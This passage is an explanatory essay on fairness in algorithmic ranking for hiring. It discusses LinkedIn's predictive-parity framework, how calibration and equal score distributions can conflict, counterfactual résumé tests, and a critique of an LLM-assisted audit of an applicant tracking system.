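A platform can combine the two approaches by choosing at random among lists that each meet the limits. The order woman, man, woman, man, man also satisfies DetGreedy's minimums and maximums at every position. Choosing the first order 52% of the time and the second 48% gives men and women equal average exposure, while every recruiter sees a list with the right proportions. The highest-scoring man then comes first only about half the time, which is easier to defend if the women's scores are close to his.

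## When judging people one at a time is still defensible

Re-rankers such as DetGreedy sometimes place an applicant above someone with a higher score. A defender of single-item scoring would object that this is the wrong correction, because a ranker is meant to estimate how well each applicant would do. On this view, if the estimates are fair, the order follows from them, and any remaining difference between groups is for employers or lawmakers to address.

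### The case for fair estimates

Suppose a platform correctly estimates, from everything it knows, each applicant's chance of doing the job well. If an employer has ten places, hiring the ten applicants with the highest estimates gives the largest expected number of good hires. Any other choice passes over somebody for a person with worse prospects. The employer owes the applicant who was passed over an explanation, and can't say that the person hired was more likely to do the job well. Saying that the applicant's group already had its share doesn't compare the two people's prospects.

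Sorting also preserves the meaning of a calibrated score. Re-ranking, by contrast, carries over any errors in the relevance estimates, so a platform that re-ranks has to correct those estimates anyway. It may be able to do that without knowing each new applicant's group.

The weak point is the step from estimates to positions, which assumes that a slightly higher estimate justifies a much better position and that the platform's ignorance about someone justifies ranking them lower. Both assumptions could be wrong even if the estimates are accurate.

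### LinkedIn's division of responsibilities

LinkedIn has published a version of this position. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) separates *equal AI treatment*, a requirement on the model, from *product equity*, which concerns how the whole product serves different groups.

For scarce positions, the framework's criterion for the model is *predictive parity*. People with the same score should have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

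$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r,\,G=A]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R=r,\,G=B]\quad\text{for every score } r.$$

This is calibration within groups, except that the shared success rate need not equal $r$. A score that runs from 0 to 1,000 can therefore satisfy it. The original scores in the first classification example do not, because they were too high for group B.

When predictive parity fails, the model underrates one group relative to the other. Fabris and colleagues mention a possible case in which a professional network's system for suggesting connections recommended women less often than men with similar success rates.

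The framework computes parity differently for models trained on single items and models trained on lists. One reason is that a list-trained score may have no fixed meaning outside its list. In ListNet, for example, adding 5 to every score in one list changes neither the order nor the loss. A score of 2 in one list may correspond to a score of 7 in another, so an auditor can't simply pool scores from different lists.

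Where nothing is scarce, the framework instead requires a minimum quality of service. This makes sense for services such as automatic captions, because a company can improve them for one group of speakers without making them worse for another.

LinkedIn thus relies on a criterion about individual scores in a setting where people compete for places. This is coherent only because the framework leaves the distribution of places to product equity. According to Behzad and colleagues, one product equity measure is a "diversity nudge", which alerts recruiters when a group is under-represented in their results and suggests different search filters. They saw no nudges in their 78 searches, but they used the cheaper version of the recruiter tool.

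The idea that equal treatment may not be enough is older than the framework. Fortune (2020) reported that LinkedIn had begun checking whether apparently neutral changes, such as a new background colour, affected some groups of users differently.

The framework's case study is People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests other profiles to someone who is looking at one. If the predicted outcome is whether a viewer opens a suggested profile, and viewers prefer to open men's profiles, a model that learns this preference can satisfy predictive parity perfectly and still show women less often.

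Outsiders also can't check predictive parity, because they see neither the scores nor the outcomes. Behzad and colleagues could count how many women appeared on the first page, but the shortage they found could occur even when predictive parity holds. If a company adopts this criterion, the public has to rely on the company's internal measurements.

LinkedIn does not appear to have published a newer framework, although its systems have changed. PPC Land (2026) reported in March that the company had rebuilt the ranking of its Feed, the stream of posts that users see, around large language models. TechFinitive reported that when users accused the Feed of favouring men, LinkedIn's Sakshi Jain, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied that demographic information plays no part in deciding what people see there.

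That reply is weaker than a claim of predictive parity, because a model can underrate a group even without data on who belongs to it. It also applies only to the Feed. LinkedIn's re-ranker for recruiters, as described in 2019, deliberately used gender.

### Fairness as a property of the score

Predictive parity and calibration within groups are properties of the score. An auditor can test them with a table of scores, groups and outcomes, without knowing who competed with whom. Another such property is that the score has the same distribution in both groups, so it does not reveal group membership.

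The impossibility result in *Scoring Is Not Enough* does not cover this last property. Singh and colleagues think it plausible that training a score is enough to reach the best trade-offs when fairness is defined this way. They do not discuss calibration, but their result does not cover it either, because calibration, like this property, doesn't depend on anyone's position in the ranking.

However, these properties can conflict. A score with the same distribution in both groups has the same average in both. If it is also calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its share of qualified members. A score can therefore have both properties only if the groups have equal shares of qualified members.

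Even with equal shares and calibrated scores, everyone at the top of the list can come from the group that the platform has more data on, as in the earlier shortlist of five.

### Same average, different spread

Suppose 50 people from each group apply. Group A has ten people at each of the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Group B has ten people at each of the scores 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. Both sets of scores are calibrated, so each group has 25 qualified members on average. The only difference is that the platform has less information about group B, perhaps because its members worked for employers that rarely appear in the training data.

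If there are 20 places, sorting gives all of them to group A. The table compares this with other ways of filling the places. The last two columns show the share of each group's qualified members who get a place.

| How the platform fills 20 places | From A | From B | Qualified people chosen | Qualified in A | Qualified in B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest scores | 20 | 0 | 16.0 | 64% | 0% |
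| Best ten from each group | 10 | 10 | 15.0 | 36% | 24% |
| Nearly equal chances for the qualified | 8 | 12 | 14.3 | 29% | 28% |
| Plain lottery (on average) | 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 20% | 20% |

A defender of fair estimates can reply that the first row reflects the information available. Nobody can tell which members of group B are qualified, and choosing more people from that group means hiring fewer qualified people. The bottom 20 applicants also all come from group A, so the scores are not biased against group B as a whole.

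I think this reply justifies the scores but not the allocation. The 25 qualified people in group B bear all the harm from the platform's ignorance, though they did nothing to cause it. Sharing that harm by taking ten people from each group also loses fairly little here, one qualified hire in 20 places.

The platform also partly controls what information it has. Suppose it gave group B a skills test that separated its members as well as group A's existing scores do. Each group would then have ten people with a score of 0.9. Sorting by score would put those 20 people at the top, and 18 of them would be qualified, nine from each group. But an employer that hires only from the top of the current list would never see how members of group B perform, so it would not collect the outcomes that could improve their scores.

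Calibration also cannot show whether a platform lacked information about a group or ignored it. A platform that knew as much about group B as about group A could discard most of what it knew about group B and still produce calibrated scores. An auditor can look for this by measuring accuracy within each group. A qualified member of group A scores above an unqualified one 82% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 58% in group B. This gap gives the auditor a reason to investigate group B's scores, but it doesn't show why they are less informative.

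### Changing one résumé

Another per-person test changes a protected characteristic on a résumé and keeps the qualifications the same. Social scientists have long sent employers matched applications of this kind. Fabris and colleagues report that in well-known studies, employers contacted black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants.

In a ranking, each person's result depends on how the model scores the other candidates. Suppose two men deserve scores of 0.80 and 0.77, two women deserve 0.79 and 0.78, and the model subtracts 0.03 from the score of every résumé with a woman's name. The table shows the result for the woman who deserves 0.78.

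| Situation | Her score | Her position |
|---|---:|---:|
| The biased model as it is | 0.75 | 4 |
| Only her résumé gets a man's name | 0.78 | 2 |
| The model stops penalising women | 0.78 | 3 |
| All four résumés have men's names | 0.78 | 3 |
| All four résumés have women's names | 0.75 | 3 |

Changing her résumé alone reveals the penalty and how much it hurts her against these rivals. But this comparison overstates what she would gain from a fair model, because the other woman would rise too. Comparing the last two rows reveals the penalty only in the scores, because a penalty applied equally to everyone leaves their positions unchanged.

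The change in position also depends on how close the other applicants' scores are. A penalty of 0.03 does not move an applicant if the next score is 0.10 lower, but it moves them down several places if many applicants have nearly the same score. An auditor therefore needs to report both the score and the position.

### An audit of an applicant tracking system

Yashwant and colleagues used language models to write and alter résumés for an audit of this kind. Their example has five jobs and 100 artificial candidates, each with a reference résumé and nine variants. The reference résumé describes a young French man who lives near work, speaks only French and has no disability. The variants change sex, age, distance from work, languages or disability, and some add a North African name.

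The paper describes changing one characteristic at a time, but every variant in the example changes at least two. One variant, for instance, is an older woman with a disability, so an auditor cannot tell which of the three differences caused an effect. Speaking a language may also be a real qualification.

Yashwant and colleagues ranked the candidates by how closely their résumés matched the job description, then compared each variant with the reference:

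| Measure | Range across the nine variants | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Average change in score | +0.0013 to +0.0074 | All pass |
| Average change in position, out of 100 | 4.3 to 5.3 | One borderline |
| Candidates entering or leaving the top ten | 1.6% to 3.2% | All pass |
| Original top ten who stay there | 84% to 92% | All pass |
| Change in the share of qualified people in the top 15 | 0 to 4 points | All pass |
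| NDCG of the top 15 | 0.780 to 0.844 | Two borderline |

The older woman with a disability had the borderline change in position. The reference résumés also had a borderline NDCG, which suggests a weakness in the ranker rather than a bias. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that stable scores do not guarantee stable positions, so an audit should measure both.

That conclusion is sound, but the audit is poor evidence about discrimination in rankings. It ranked each variant only against other résumés of the same variant, as in the last two rows of the four-person example. A uniform penalty on older women would therefore leave every position unchanged. The change in average score could reveal such a penalty, and in the audit every average rose slightly.

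The same design undermines the audit's use of the four-fifths rule. Each variant fills exactly ten places from 100 candidates, so every variant has the same selection rate. The audit instead compares the share of the original top ten who remain with the 80% threshold. The 3.2% figure also means that eight of the 50 shortlisted people, or 16%, lost their places, which is a larger change than the figure suggests.

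It is also unclear whether the protected characteristics caused these movements. A language model rewrote each résumé, and different wording alone can change a match score. Rewriting the reference résumés without changing any characteristic would have been a useful control, showing how far people moved because of wording alone. The paper does propose a check that the qualifications stayed the same, but the check uses the difference in match scores, which is also the audit's measure of bias.

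Yashwant and colleagues present the results as a worked example from a single run, not as findings about a deployed system. They say repeated trials are needed before anyone relies on such results.

LinkedIn users have tried a less controlled version. *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (Hinchliffe, 2025) reported that women were changing their profiles in November 2025 to see whether posting as men would increase their reach. The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* described one Black woman whose reach fell sharply when she posted as a white man and fell further when she posted as a Black man. Other users saw no meaningful change. Each user's posts competed with different posts each day, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the profile from that of the competition.

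Even a perfectly controlled test measures only the direct effect of what the auditor changes. If the model in the example with different spreads ignored group membership, changing the name on a résumé would have no effect, but group A would still get all 20 places. Conversely, a re-ranker that reserves places for women would fail the test by design, because changing an applicant's gender can change their position.

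### When per-person criteria are enough

Per-person criteria can be enough when places are not scarce. Suppose the employer in the example with different spreads will interview everyone with a score of at least 0.5, in no particular order. It then interviews 30 people from each group, and interviewing one person doesn't take a place from another. If it could interview only the 20 highest scorers, it would interview nobody from group B.

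Even without the limit on interviews, not every fairness criterion holds. The employer would interview 84% of the qualified people in group A and 66% of those in group B, because its information about group B is still worse. But this is now an ordinary classification problem, so the employer can lower the threshold for group B, or interview everybody, without taking an interview away from anyone in group A. The four assumptions behind classifier methods hold as long as the employer has time for all the interviews and the value of an interview to an applicant doesn't depend on who else gets one.

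Per-person criteria are also enough when the claim is only about the scores themselves. A platform may claim that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of success in both groups, or that changing the name on a résumé does not change its score. Evidence about individual scores can establish either claim, however scarce the places are, but it cannot establish that the people competing for those places get a fair share of them.
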